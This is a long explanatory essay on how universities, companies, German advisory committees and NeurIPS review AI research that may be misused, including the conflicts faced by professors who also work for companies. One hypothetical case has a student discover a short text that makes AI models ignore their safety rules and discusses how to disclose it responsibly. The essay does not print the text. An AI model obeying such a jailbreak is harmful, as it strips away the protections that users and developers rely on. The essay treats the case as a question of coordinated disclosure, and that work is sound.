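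Federal oversight still only partly covers privately funded research. A university that receives federal life-science money must also look for dangerous projects that other sponsors pay for, and report them every year. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, although ignoring this advice may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping dangerous research everywhere would require new legislation.

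### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Stanford University began its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover harms that institutional review boards (IRBs) leave out. To ensure that AI researchers took part, its organisers tied the review to grants. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI projects across departments, agreed not to release money until applicants had completed the review.

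Applicants write a short statement, usually about a page for a small project, on the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other countries. They must also explain how they will design the research to reduce those risks. The organisers ask them to imagine someone else building on the work, or a company outside their control copying it. In early versions of the statement, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring specific measures.

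HAI first selects the proposals it wants to fund on scientific merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each proposal, including one from the project's broad field and one with a different background. The panel has included philosophers, sociologists, computer scientists and doctors. Members score their concern from 1 to 5, meet to discuss the most worrying proposals, and either recommend funding or ask the researchers to respond. The panel's first comments are anonymous, to avoid damaging relations between colleagues. The exchange takes one to two weeks, and HAI makes the final decision.

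In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back 16 (39%), including all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project. That could mean that the researchers fixed the problems or that the panel was reluctant to refuse colleagues, and the figures alone don't show which. The panel raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, and on eight of them it pointed out possible deliberate misuses that the applicants had not mentioned.

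Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers who had applied for small grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. All who answered were willing to go through the review again, though some only if they had to. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that it had influenced the design of their research, including four of the six whom the panel had asked to revise. With so few answers, the true overall share could plausibly lie between 37% and 77%. In longer interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a specific change, and one team had made privacy the main question of its project.

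These answers are encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers judged their own behaviour, nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The survey also could not show whether any project became less dangerous.

In one case, a team wanted to build AI models that analyse satellite and aerial data for environmental purposes. The applicants recognised that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to train their own. Panel members replied that the applicants were only assuming that a misuser would find other data more attractive. The panel let the project go ahead without requiring an answer, so it did not settle whether the models would give these governments anything they couldn't already get.

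In the second case, which resembled MegaSyn, researchers proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While completing a page of paperwork for the ESR, they realised from the examples in its instructions that someone could use the software to find poisons, a possibility the MegaSyn team had missed. They promised to explain the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted more, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists. They found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR for help. In response, the ESR began work on a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

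By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, involving more than 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of the projects, second only to bias at 80%. Nobody appears to have published a fuller evaluation in 2025 or 2026. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), a study of research papers that mentions the ESR in passing, concludes that such institutional measures have raised awareness but have "a long way to go" in changing research practice.

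The main weakness of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) for publication decisions is timing. The panel reads a plan, and a team may find its most dangerous result two years later. Researchers report to the funder annually, which gives the university another chance to look, but nobody has to approve the paper. One team, which was developing sensors to detect stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project, and this was the closest thing to a condition on publication. The ESR also reaches only people who apply to participating funders, so a professor with other money can avoid it.

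### Germany's advisory committees

Germany has extended university review much further but given it much less authority. The 2012 bird-flu dispute led to a long debate in Germany about whether to regulate risky research by law, in which scientists argued that they should regulate themselves. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, issued recommendations in 2014 and set up a Joint Committee to promote them. The ten recommendations include considering the risks of publication and creating local advisory committees (Lengauer, 2022, *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung in Deutschland*).

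These local bodies are called Committees for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research, or KEFs from their German initials. They can consider any subject, including AI. Research counts as security-relevant if someone could misuse its results to harm life, health, freedom, the environment or peaceful coexistence, among other things. It is "of concern" if the misuse could happen directly and the damage would be significant. Britta Siegmund, who co-chairs the Joint Committee, said in Dreyer's *Militärforschung* (2026) that not much research meets such a strict definition.

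In *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024) count at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. Surveys found that these committees discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and gave clearly negative advice in nine, or about 7%. Each committee therefore discussed roughly one case in eight years, whereas Stanford's panel considered 41 in its first year.

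Worrying research may be rare, as the Joint Committee concludes from the small number of cases. But a committee generally hears of a project only when a researcher or an institution asks for advice, and Siegmund thinks many lead researchers do not realise that the responsibility is theirs. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also report that many committees are not yet an established part of their institutions and can lose the expertise they have gained. The count therefore leaves out any cases that people should have brought forward but did not. Stanford avoids this problem within its own programme by reviewing everything the funder wants to support.

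A KEF only advises, so the researcher may go ahead even after a negative opinion. Siegmund says the committees protect scientists, who can show that they asked for an independent view before starting or publishing risky work. The advice may also favour publication. Leopoldina's *The Handling of Security-Relevant Research in Germany* points out that failing to publish can also be wrong, for instance if it delays a vaccine or another protective measure.

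The committees' work has broadened to include questions about foreign partners, military sponsors and export controls. In 2024, the presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina warned against overburdening the committees with new tasks. A committee that spends its time checking a partner university in China has less time to decide whether a method is safe to publish. In 2026, the DFG announced a further report from the Joint Committee, *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* ("Scientific self-regulation and responsibility for security").

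### Company and university compared

The table describes common practice, and individual institutions differ.

| | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Managers and internal reviewers, with a final approver whom outsiders often cannot identify | The authors, unless a funder or a safety rule limits them |
| When | Mostly once there is a paper to review | Mostly before the money arrives or the data collection begins |
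| On what grounds | Possible misuse, but also trade secrets, patents, legal risk and reputation | Harm to volunteers, dangerous biology or, in a few places, harm to society |
| With what record | Internal messages and documents, which the public rarely sees | Public rules and some written reviews, but often nothing when the authors decide alone |
| What follows a breach | Discipline or dismissal, and possibly a lawsuit over confidential information | Loss of funding if the authors broke its conditions; usually nothing if they ignored advice |

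Companies are better than universities at stopping a paper, because their reviewers see the finished result and can hold it immediately. A university committee that approved the project two years earlier can do neither. Companies can also consider effects on people outside the study. Microsoft's research ethics programme, started in 2013, considers effects on communities and societies that an ordinary IRB would exclude, and Bernstein and colleagues drew on it when they designed the Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

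However, a long approval process does not guarantee good judgment about harm. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) found no well-established processes for dealing with harm that computing research may cause after publication. A company may have experienced lawyers to check for trade secrets but nobody with comparable training to judge misuse.

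Universities are better than companies at getting unwelcome findings published. DeepMind reportedly blocked a comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 that Stanford or Oregon would have allowed, even if Google had paid for it. Their rules are also public, so a researcher can point to the clause that a sponsor is trying to break. At Stanford, people from several disciplines comment while the project can still change, so researchers can fix problems with less work than rewriting a finished paper would take.

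Companies and universities could easily borrow from each other. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require an ethics review before it assigns interns or staff to a project, much as Stanford does before it releases a grant. Universities could offer authors a quick, confidential check of a finished manuscript. The committees that American universities must now create could do this, as Wisconsin's reviewers already do for dual-use biology, but they would need members who understand AI, since the federal rules require only expertise in the life sciences. The check should remain advisory for most papers, because a general veto would give universities a power over findings that they deny their sponsors.

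## Researchers who hold both a university and a company post

Researchers with dual affiliation, meaning they hold both a university post and a company post, may have to follow two sets of rules for the same paper. The company expects to approve the paper before outsiders see it, while the university won't let even a sponsor veto its researchers' findings. When one of these researchers finds something dangerous, the first problem is to work out which job produced the finding, because that affects who may hold it back.

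### Ways of holding two jobs

Universities commonly let professors consult for companies one day a week or spend a sabbatical in industry. Longer arrangements need special rules. UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies that do research together, describes the rules at the University of Washington's computer science school in *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024). Of the school's 75 tenure-track professors, 19 also worked for companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA. Professors who have used up two years of ordinary leave can apply to spend up to a third of their time on leave with no end date, or up to half their time for four years. To continue at half time after that, they must resign half of their university post.

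| Arrangement | How the time divides | Where a dispute over a paper is likely to start |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | About one day a week for the company, beside a full university job | The professor uses the same ideas in both places |
| Leave | Mostly or entirely at the company, often for a year or two | Students at the university continue a project that the professor now also pursues for the company |
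| Split time | A fixed share for each employer, sometimes four days to one | One project uses both employers' time, equipment or data |
| Founder with a chair | A university job, plus a company that the professor partly owns | A student's finding could change the value of the professor's shares |

Professors who start companies, such as the MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, have the most direct financial interest. Some universities therefore limit what founders may do. The University of Washington's *UW Faculty Code Regarding "Involvement with Commercial Enterprise, Deeper than Consulting"* (1999) warned against approving a management job, day-to-day work or a key continuing scientific role in a firm. Under the University of Missouri–St. Louis's *Conflict of Interest Policy for Student Engagement in Faculty Enterprise*, a committee decides whether professors may involve students in their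 businesses and can appoint a monitor for the student.

### What the contracts claim

Each employer usually claims the inventions a researcher makes for it. Marquette University, for example, claims whatever its staff create within the scope of their university jobs, under grants and contracts, or with significant use of its resources. A company wants to be sure that no university will claim work the company has paid for.

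UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021), written for the professor and both employers to sign, tries to separate the two employers' claims to the professor's work. The university gives up any claim to what the professor creates at the company or with its resources, and the company does the same for university work. These waivers cover code, algorithms and ideas as well as patents. They work well if the two jobs are separate, as the signatories must declare. But if a professor has an idea on a university day and develops it on the company's computers, each employer could cite the other's waiver and claim the result.

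The sample letter doesn't mention approval of papers and leaves the professor's contract with the company unchanged, so any requirement in that contract for approval before publication still applies. UIDP recognizes that publication terms need negotiating, since UIDP (2020) includes the ability to publish and rights over data in a checklist for joint posts.

A confidentiality clause can restrict a paper even when the company has no claim to the invention. A professor who has read a company's internal reports on attacks against its models will find it hard to prove that a new attack was not based on those reports. Students who work directly with a company may also have to sign confidentiality agreements. Marquette wants these agreements to be clear to students and not to require them to disclose unpatented research.

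A professor's promise to keep research confidential does not automatically bind anyone else. The University of Nebraska lets researchers waive their right to publish for specified periods in special circumstances. It discourages this, however, and will not waive the right on behalf of its staff or students. A student who has signed nothing may therefore be free to publish a result that the professor cannot discuss.

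### Facebook's model and what became of it

In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, was the best-known advocate of researchers splitting their time between a company and a university. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent 80% of his time at the company and remained a professor at New York University. According to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*, Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles.

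LeCun presented the programme as a partnership with universities. He told reporters that Facebook took only one or two people from each school and was "not too possessive about IP" (intellectual property), so that ideas could move between the two jobs. GeekWire reported that the company was also giving the universities millions of dollars and planned to support doctoral students who worked with its researchers. These policies were generous, but Facebook could change them more easily than it could change a contract.

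Meta later tightened its control over research publications, before LeCun left. According to The Decoder, researchers in the laboratory he had founded saw this as a limit on their academic freedom. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports that he told colleagues in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that he was still a professor at NYU, so he was going from splitting his time between NYU and Meta to founding a company while still a professor.

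In the announcement that Fortune (2025) quoted, LeCun described the new company, AMI, as a continuation of research he had pursued for years with colleagues at Meta, "at NYU, and beyond". He had done this research while working for two employers and was taking it to a third, so a contract that assigns every idea to one job doesn't suit such research well.

Meta has continued to hire professors. In June 2026 it made Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, its vice-president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Song had co-founded Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up from which Meta hired several people that month. About three months later, Meta parted ways with the Virtue AI group. A spokesperson said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). A company job can end long before a doctoral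 project does, so somebody should decide in advance what happens to unfinished papers.

### The argument against two masters

Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, three computer science professors, criticized Facebook's dual-affiliation model in a 2018 blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". They argued that dual affiliation harms students and hinders research and innovation.

Doctoral students may get little time with a professor who also works for a company. If the professor gives the company four days a week, spends half of the remaining eight-hour day on teaching and meetings, and has six doctoral students, each student gets about 40 minutes a week. The professor also writes their references and helps decide whether they graduate, so a student who thinks the company has too much influence over a project would find it hard to object.

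The harm to research depends on which questions people stop asking. Simon DeDeo, a Carnegie Mellon professor, told Axios that a university researcher might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might study whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. Both are legitimate subjects, but only the first is likely to produce a finding the company would not want.

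Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and a former Google employee, described a milder form of pressure in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018). He thought people moving between universities and companies created "somewhat of a conflict of interest". He said he would speak out if a company did something really bad, but that complaining publicly about a smaller frustration made little business sense because it was usually part of a bigger relationship. A professor who draws most of a salary from a company probably feels this pressure more than a dean with a secure job, and may not write a critical paper even if no reviewer would block it.

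Some institutions accept the argument completely. Martin Stratmann, then president of Germany's Max Planck Society, told Matthews that the society did not allow joint appointments, because it wanted to set its own rules and rely on its own ethics councils.

### What the defenders reply

Supporters of joint posts argue that the alternative is losing the professor altogether. Moore estimated that companies paid three to five times a university salary for the scarcest skills, and that his faculty of about 200 lost 10 to 15 people a year to industry and gained only about five. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington told UIDP that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero". The argument is sound if the professor would otherwise have resigned, but weaker if the professor would have stayed or if the part-time post stops the department from hiring someone full-time.

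Joint posts give researchers data and computing power that few universities can afford. Axios pointed out that these researchers also spend less time chasing grants. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook and still advised students, said company researchers chose their own subjects and could publish results that reflected badly on their employer. Murray Shanahan, who worked for DeepMind and Imperial College London, had worried about losing independence but told Matthews that after a year it was "so far, so good". Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Uber's chief scientist, said the field's norm favoured openness, except for commercially sensitive information.

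These people knew the arrangements firsthand, but they were also describing their own employers. DeepMind's spokeswoman did not answer when Matthews asked whether the company restricted what its dual-affiliated academics could publish. The reports of DeepMind's embargo and Meta's tighter controls appeared seven years later. Even if the defenders were entirely right about 2018, a student who chose an adviser because of their assurances could have faced very different rules before finishing a degree.

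Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested that professors split their time equally between the university and the company as a compromise. That would help with supervision, but a professor with half a company salary would still have a conflict of interest. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies fund university chairs, fellowships and grants. Professors would then have one employer, but their departments would depend on the companies' money.

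### What the studies measured

The best evidence for the defenders comes from *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), a Harvard Business School working paper. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement received 115 citations on average, against 38 for the rest. Much of that gap could exist because companies hire the best researchers. To account for this, Yue identified 3,965 dual-affiliated AI researchers, who had written 77,847 papers, and compared each person's work on company teams with their work on university teams.

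Most of the gap came from which researchers the companies hired. For the same researcher, company involvement was associated with 12% to 44% more field-adjusted citations, depending on the method. It also raised by more than half the chance that a paper would be among the 5% most cited. The effect was stronger at companies that published more research, which Yue took as a measure of their resources.

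Yue explains this as a trade-off. A university researcher picks the project with the greatest scientific value, while a company steers the researcher towards projects that are valuable to it but provides more resources. When a project is valuable to both science and the company, the researcher gets the resources and gives up little scientific value. Yue's example is Geoffrey Hinton, who went from the University of Toronto to Google and helped develop a way of transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller one. Google wanted models that would run on phones, and the paper became one of the most cited in AI. The drawback Yue found is that researchers working with companies did less work on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics, and more on computer science, engineering and language processing.

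Citations measure influence, not honesty or safety, and a paper on a dangerous method can attract many. The study also relies on published papers, so it leaves out any that a company blocked, which could distort the comparison. Suppose a professor writes ten papers with each team, and in each set five will earn 20 citations and five will earn 40, for an average of 30. If the company blocks three of the less interesting papers, the average for its remaining seven rises to about 34, a 14% increase unrelated to its resources. If it instead blocks the most valuable papers to keep them from competitors, the bias is in the opposite direction. Yue tested several other explanations, but nobody can tell from a list of publications how many papers a company blocked.

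Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, measured how common company ties are in natural language processing research. They collected 58,687 papers from the field's main venues and identified industry affiliations by searching for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". Of these papers, 27.65% had at least one author with an industry affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024.

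Bosten and Kleinberg count each of these papers as containing a conflict of interest, but they don't claim that the findings are biased. The count is also only a rough guide to dual affiliation, because it includes a paper by a full-time professor and a full-time Google engineer, neither of whom has two jobs, and misses a professor who consults for Google but gives only a university address. For evidence of bias, they cite other fields. In one analysis of nutrition research, studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as those with no industry money. As of 2026, nobody appears to have made a comparable measurement for AI.

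*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), a more hostile account, compares technology companies with cigarette makers. From 1954 the tobacco industry funded a lot of university research, much of it sound. But its lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money can serve the same four purposes: improving their image, influencing universities' decisions, steering researchers' questions and finding sympathetic academics.

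Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of the ethics-related workshops at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. This shows that companies were well represented, but not that anyone softened a conclusion. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that their analogy between technology and tobacco companies is imperfect, and they do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits exposed their documents.

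The philosopher Craig Callender shares many of these concerns but calls the paper dated and its dataset very small. Another philosopher, Victor Kumar, objects to comparing AI companies to cigarette makers, because people who accept the comparison will want to stop research connected with the companies and will not be satisfied with disclosure. Abdalla and Abdalla do want to go further than disclosure, by ending or severely reducing such ties. But the tobacco case is useful even to someone who rejects that remedy, because it shows that a funder can mislead the public with accurate papers by choosing which questions to pay for.

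### How much should authors disclose?

In July 2026, Callender and Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors declare their conflicts of interest. They cited the growing ties between philosophers and AI companies. In their post *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026), they describe existing norms in philosophy as "basically non-existent". About 170 people had signed the letter by the time they published the post.

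The open letter extracted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) asks authors to declare paid jobs, consultancy, grants and investments. It also covers non-financial ties: past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a relevant company's employees. Access to models is important in AI research because a company can withdraw it from a critic without cutting anyone's pay.

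Kumar supports disclosure of funding but thinks parts of the letter go too far. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, on Open Questions Blog, he objects to declaring personal relationships, asking for disclosures on papers already in print, and retracting a paper when a correction would do. He also argues that philosophers have stronger incentives to criticise AI than to praise it, since journals and funders reward people who find problems. Callender replied that a few industry-funded researchers can do great harm even when most of their field disagrees with them, as happened with tobacco and climate change.

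Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, worried about the burden of disclosure, because an academic who travels often may be unable to work out who sponsored every conference trip over twenty years. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company and had no objection to disclosing it, asked whether journals would later refuse authors who do such work. Callender answered that the letter's only request is for transparency, though he thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco.

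Disclosing the financial items seems easy to justify, because it takes an author only a few lines and gives readers information they cannot get from the argument. Personal relationships are different, because printing them exposes another person who may have had no part in the paper. An author could tell the editor about those in confidence. Kumar is also right that retraction should depend on whether the paper itself is unreliable.

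Disclosure is also limited for researchers with two jobs, because readers learn who paid the author of a published paper but not what changes a company required or which papers it stopped. Partnership on AI suggests that authors report corporate edits, which would reveal the changes but not the blocked papers. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main language-processing conferences do not require even a basic disclosure statement, which a box on the submission form would provide.

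### A hazardous result from two jobs

Suppose a professor works for an AI company from Monday to Thursday and for a university on Friday. A doctoral student at the university, paid from a federal grant, finds a short piece of text that makes AI models ignore their safety rules. The student used university computers and models that anyone can download. The professor tries the text at the company and finds that it also works on an unreleased model. The professor then uses the company's internal records to explain why it works, and writes up the explanation on a Friday.

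The text also works on products from two competitors. All three companies expect repairs to take 90 days. The professor's contract requires company approval for papers, and the company's lawyers want to hold this one for 180 days. The student, who must submit a thesis in 120 days, has signed nothing with the company.

| Part of the work | Equipment and data | Contract that matters most | Who can hold it back |
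|---|---|---|---|
| The student's discovery | University computers, public models | The federal grant and university rules | The authors; the company has no direct power over the student |
| Tests on the unreleased model | Company computers and model | The professor's company contract | The company |
| The explanation | Internal company records | The confidentiality clause, even though the professor wrote on a Friday | The company |
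| The student's code and raw results | University computers | University ownership rules | Often the university |

The company can therefore keep its own model and records out of the paper, but it can't stop the student from describing the discovery. It may be able to stop the professor from being named as an author, if the professor's contract covers everything they publish about AI. The student would then have to choose between publishing without the adviser's name and waiting for the company. The student is free to choose, but few students would defy an adviser who will help judge their thesis.

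Ownership determines who may delay the paper, but not whether delay is wise. A 90-day delay is justified here because it gives the three companies time to repair their products. Waiting longer would gain little, since downloaded models would stay vulnerable. The authors could warn everyone affected, publish after the repair and leave out the exact text. The company should have to justify its other 90 days separately, by naming the harm they would prevent.

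The professor's two jobs create another problem that ownership rules don't address. The professor's company learned of the flaw first, so it could repair its own product while its competitors' customers remained exposed, and it might even benefit from looking safer than its competitors. The professor should ask the university to warn all three companies on the same day, or immediately if a test has already alerted one of them.

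A safety repair need not make the thesis late. UC Davis' *Faculty Responsibility to Students* allows no delay in submitting a dissertation, but the student may ask the library to delay its release so that someone can apply for a patent. A university could allow the same for a safety repair. If the repair took 180 days, the student would submit on day 120 to examiners who had agreed to confidentiality, and the library would release the sensitive chapter 60 days later. The student would own the thesis but perhaps not all the material behind it. Under the University of Illinois' *Intellectual Property Ownership Determination Matrix*, for example, graduate students own the copyright in their theses, the university owns the original records, and nobody should put software online without authorisation.

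If a student uses data from an adviser's company or signs its confidentiality agreement, the company could hold back a chapter that the student needs for the degree. Some universities try to prevent this. UC Davis permits students to do research at a company only if their adviser has no significant financial interest in it and they can publish their university work without delay. UC San Diego's *COI for Graduate Students/ Postdoctoral Scholars* does not let a student's project in a mentor's laboratory overlap with the invention or mission of the mentor's company. Such rules take away some of the data and computing power that make joint posts attractive, but this seems reasonable for a thesis because the student needs the degree more than the company's data.

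### Terms to settle before the work starts

Most of the trouble in this case comes from questions that nobody answered in advance. Professors are most likely to get good answers while the company is still trying to hire them, and students are most likely to get them before choosing a thesis topic. The professor and both employers could agree on the following terms in writing and give every student a copy.

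1. **Which job a project belongs to.** Each project has one home, and a student's thesis work always belongs to the university. Anyone who wants to use the other employer's equipment or data asks first and records what they used.
2. **What the company may review.** It can remove its own confidential information from university papers, within a fixed period such as 60 days. It gets no approval over the rest, even when the professor is an author.
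3. **When a hazard justifies a longer delay.** The person asking for it names the harm and gives an end date. Someone at the university with no stake in the company decides, after hearing from the authors and from experts on the hazard.
4. **Who receives a warning.** Everyone who can repair the flaw hears at the same time, including the company's competitors.
5. **How the student can finish.** A second adviser from outside the company joins the project at the beginning, as the University of Washington requires for students who take part in a professor's company work. The student can submit on time, whatever happens to the public copy.
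6. **What happens if a job ends.** The agreement states who finishes a joint paper, who keeps the data and which confidentiality duties continue. Otherwise a professor who leaves the company could lose the records needed to answer questions about a published result.
7. **What readers learn.** Each paper lists both jobs, any shares or special access to models, and any changes that the company required.

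## Review by conferences, journals and preprint servers

Once authors and their employers agree to release a paper, they usually submit it to a conference or journal. These venues have their own rules about harmful research, which apply equally to company and university authors. AI researchers send much of their best work to conferences, which review thousands of papers at once on a fixed schedule. Many authors also post their papers on a preprint server.

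### What a venue can do, and when

| Point in the paper's life | What the venue can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Publish rules of conduct, for example on warning a company about a flaw in its product | Authors have to know the rules and follow them |
| Submission | Require a statement of likely consequences, or a completed checklist | The authors have finished most of the work |
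| Review | Send the paper to ethics reviewers | Somebody has to notice the problem first |
| Decision | Accept the paper on condition that the authors change it, or reject it | The authors can publish elsewhere |
| After publication | Investigate, correct or withdraw the paper | Readers keep their copies |

### The 2020 impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

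The official NeurIPS guidance was unclear about what would happen to authors who admitted a risk. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that on one page NeurIPS ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, but on another it warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. These policies are compatible, because NeurIPS could judge the research separately from the statement. But authors worried about rejection still had some reason to write as little as possible.

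Reviewers could also flag a paper for further ethical review. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics advisers. Of these 13 papers, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. According to the organisers' account, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), some authors had to discuss risks more clearly and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset.

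### What authors wrote about misuse

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. Roughly 10% of all papers, and 25% of theory papers, effectively opted out. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and discussed misuse in detail.

Authors used an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative" per statement, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times in the whole collection, compared with 403 times for "privacy". At most 6% of the statements therefore contained "malicious", though some authors will have described misuse in other words.

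Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Of these, 24% discussed bias or fairness, 19% discussed privacy, and 6% discussed effects on the media, mostly misinformation. Authors who raised misuse often wrote that a malicious actor could use the technology to spread fake news or impersonate someone. Others added a brief caveat at the end of an otherwise favourable statement. One paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, concluded that any such method, including its own, might have military uses.

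Another group argued that its method only improved on existing capabilities and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. This marginal-risk argument may well have been right, but to judge it, a reader would need to know how large the improvement was and who could not already do the same thing.

The statements were thin partly because authors spent little time on them. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Sixteen per cent had asked for outside help. Authors also gained little from writing a thorough statement, because NeurIPS set no quality standard.

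### From the checklist to the 2026 rules

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist that includes a question about whether the paper discusses possible harm to society. Authors can put that discussion anywhere in the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the 2024 wording, which states that much basic research has no particular application but tells authors to point out any "direct path" to a harmful one. Suggested remedies include restricting access to a model and publishing defences alongside attacks.

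The answers can still be very general. *Know What You Need* (2026), a paper on training large models more efficiently, mentions in an appendix that cheaper training may help people build harmful models. That is honest and probably enough for a modest technical improvement, but the same sentence would fit almost any paper on efficient training. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) calls the NeurIPS checklist "long and tedious" and argues that such lists make ethics look like bureaucracy. It suggests that conferences collect ethics statements a week before the paper is due, which might produce better statements but leaves too little time to change the research.

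In 2021 NeurIPS also began sending all flagged papers, including technically weak ones, to ethics reviewers so that all authors could learn from the comments. The table gives the published results.

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Reported outcomes on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Only the 13 sent to ethics advisers are known | Unknown | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
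| 2021 | 265 in the main track | 2.9% | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | None published |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | None published |

The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), which adds that a separate track for datasets rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 500 flagged papers for 2022, but NeurIPS (2023) later gave the total as 474. The 2024 count is from NeurIPS (2024). The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 submissions for 2025 but does not give the number of flagged papers. No figures appear to be public for 2026.

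Rejection on ethical grounds is therefore very rare, at least in the years with published results. In 2021, the organisers rejected only one main-track paper on these grounds, partly because they judged that the authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. A journal could have given the authors another three months to make the changes.

Most flags also have little to do with dangerous results. Of the 395 main-track papers flagged in 2023, reviewers marked 76 for inappropriate applications, the category closest to misuse, and 122 for bias or discrimination. In 2021, however, the common problems included attacks on publicly available systems whose owners had not been properly warned.

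Reviewers often disagree about what to flag. In 2021, two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three papers in common, so each committee caught about one in seven of the papers that the other had flagged. That overlap is more than chance would produce, since random flagging would have given less than one shared paper on average, but a dangerous paper still had a good chance of going unflagged. Ethics reviewers also disagreed in about a quarter of the papers that two of them assessed, with one seeing an ethical issue and the other not.

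The organisers responded by searching submissions for keywords such as "surveillance" and by writing clearer rules. NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The current version, in the handbook published by NeurIPS (2026), bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It tells authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures when they expose a security flaw, and to release high-risk models with safeguards such as conditions on access. Its reading list includes the MegaSyn paper.

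For NeurIPS 2026, ethics reviewers each took up to five papers between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August. They only advise, although in 2020 the conference's communications chair told VentureBeat, in *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, that a flagged paper would need their approval. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject a paper in extreme cases whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after publication and revoke its published status.

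The handbook asks reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm. Partnership on AI had made a similar recommendation. Authors of accepted papers must also declare funding and competing interests from the previous three years, including part-time company jobs.

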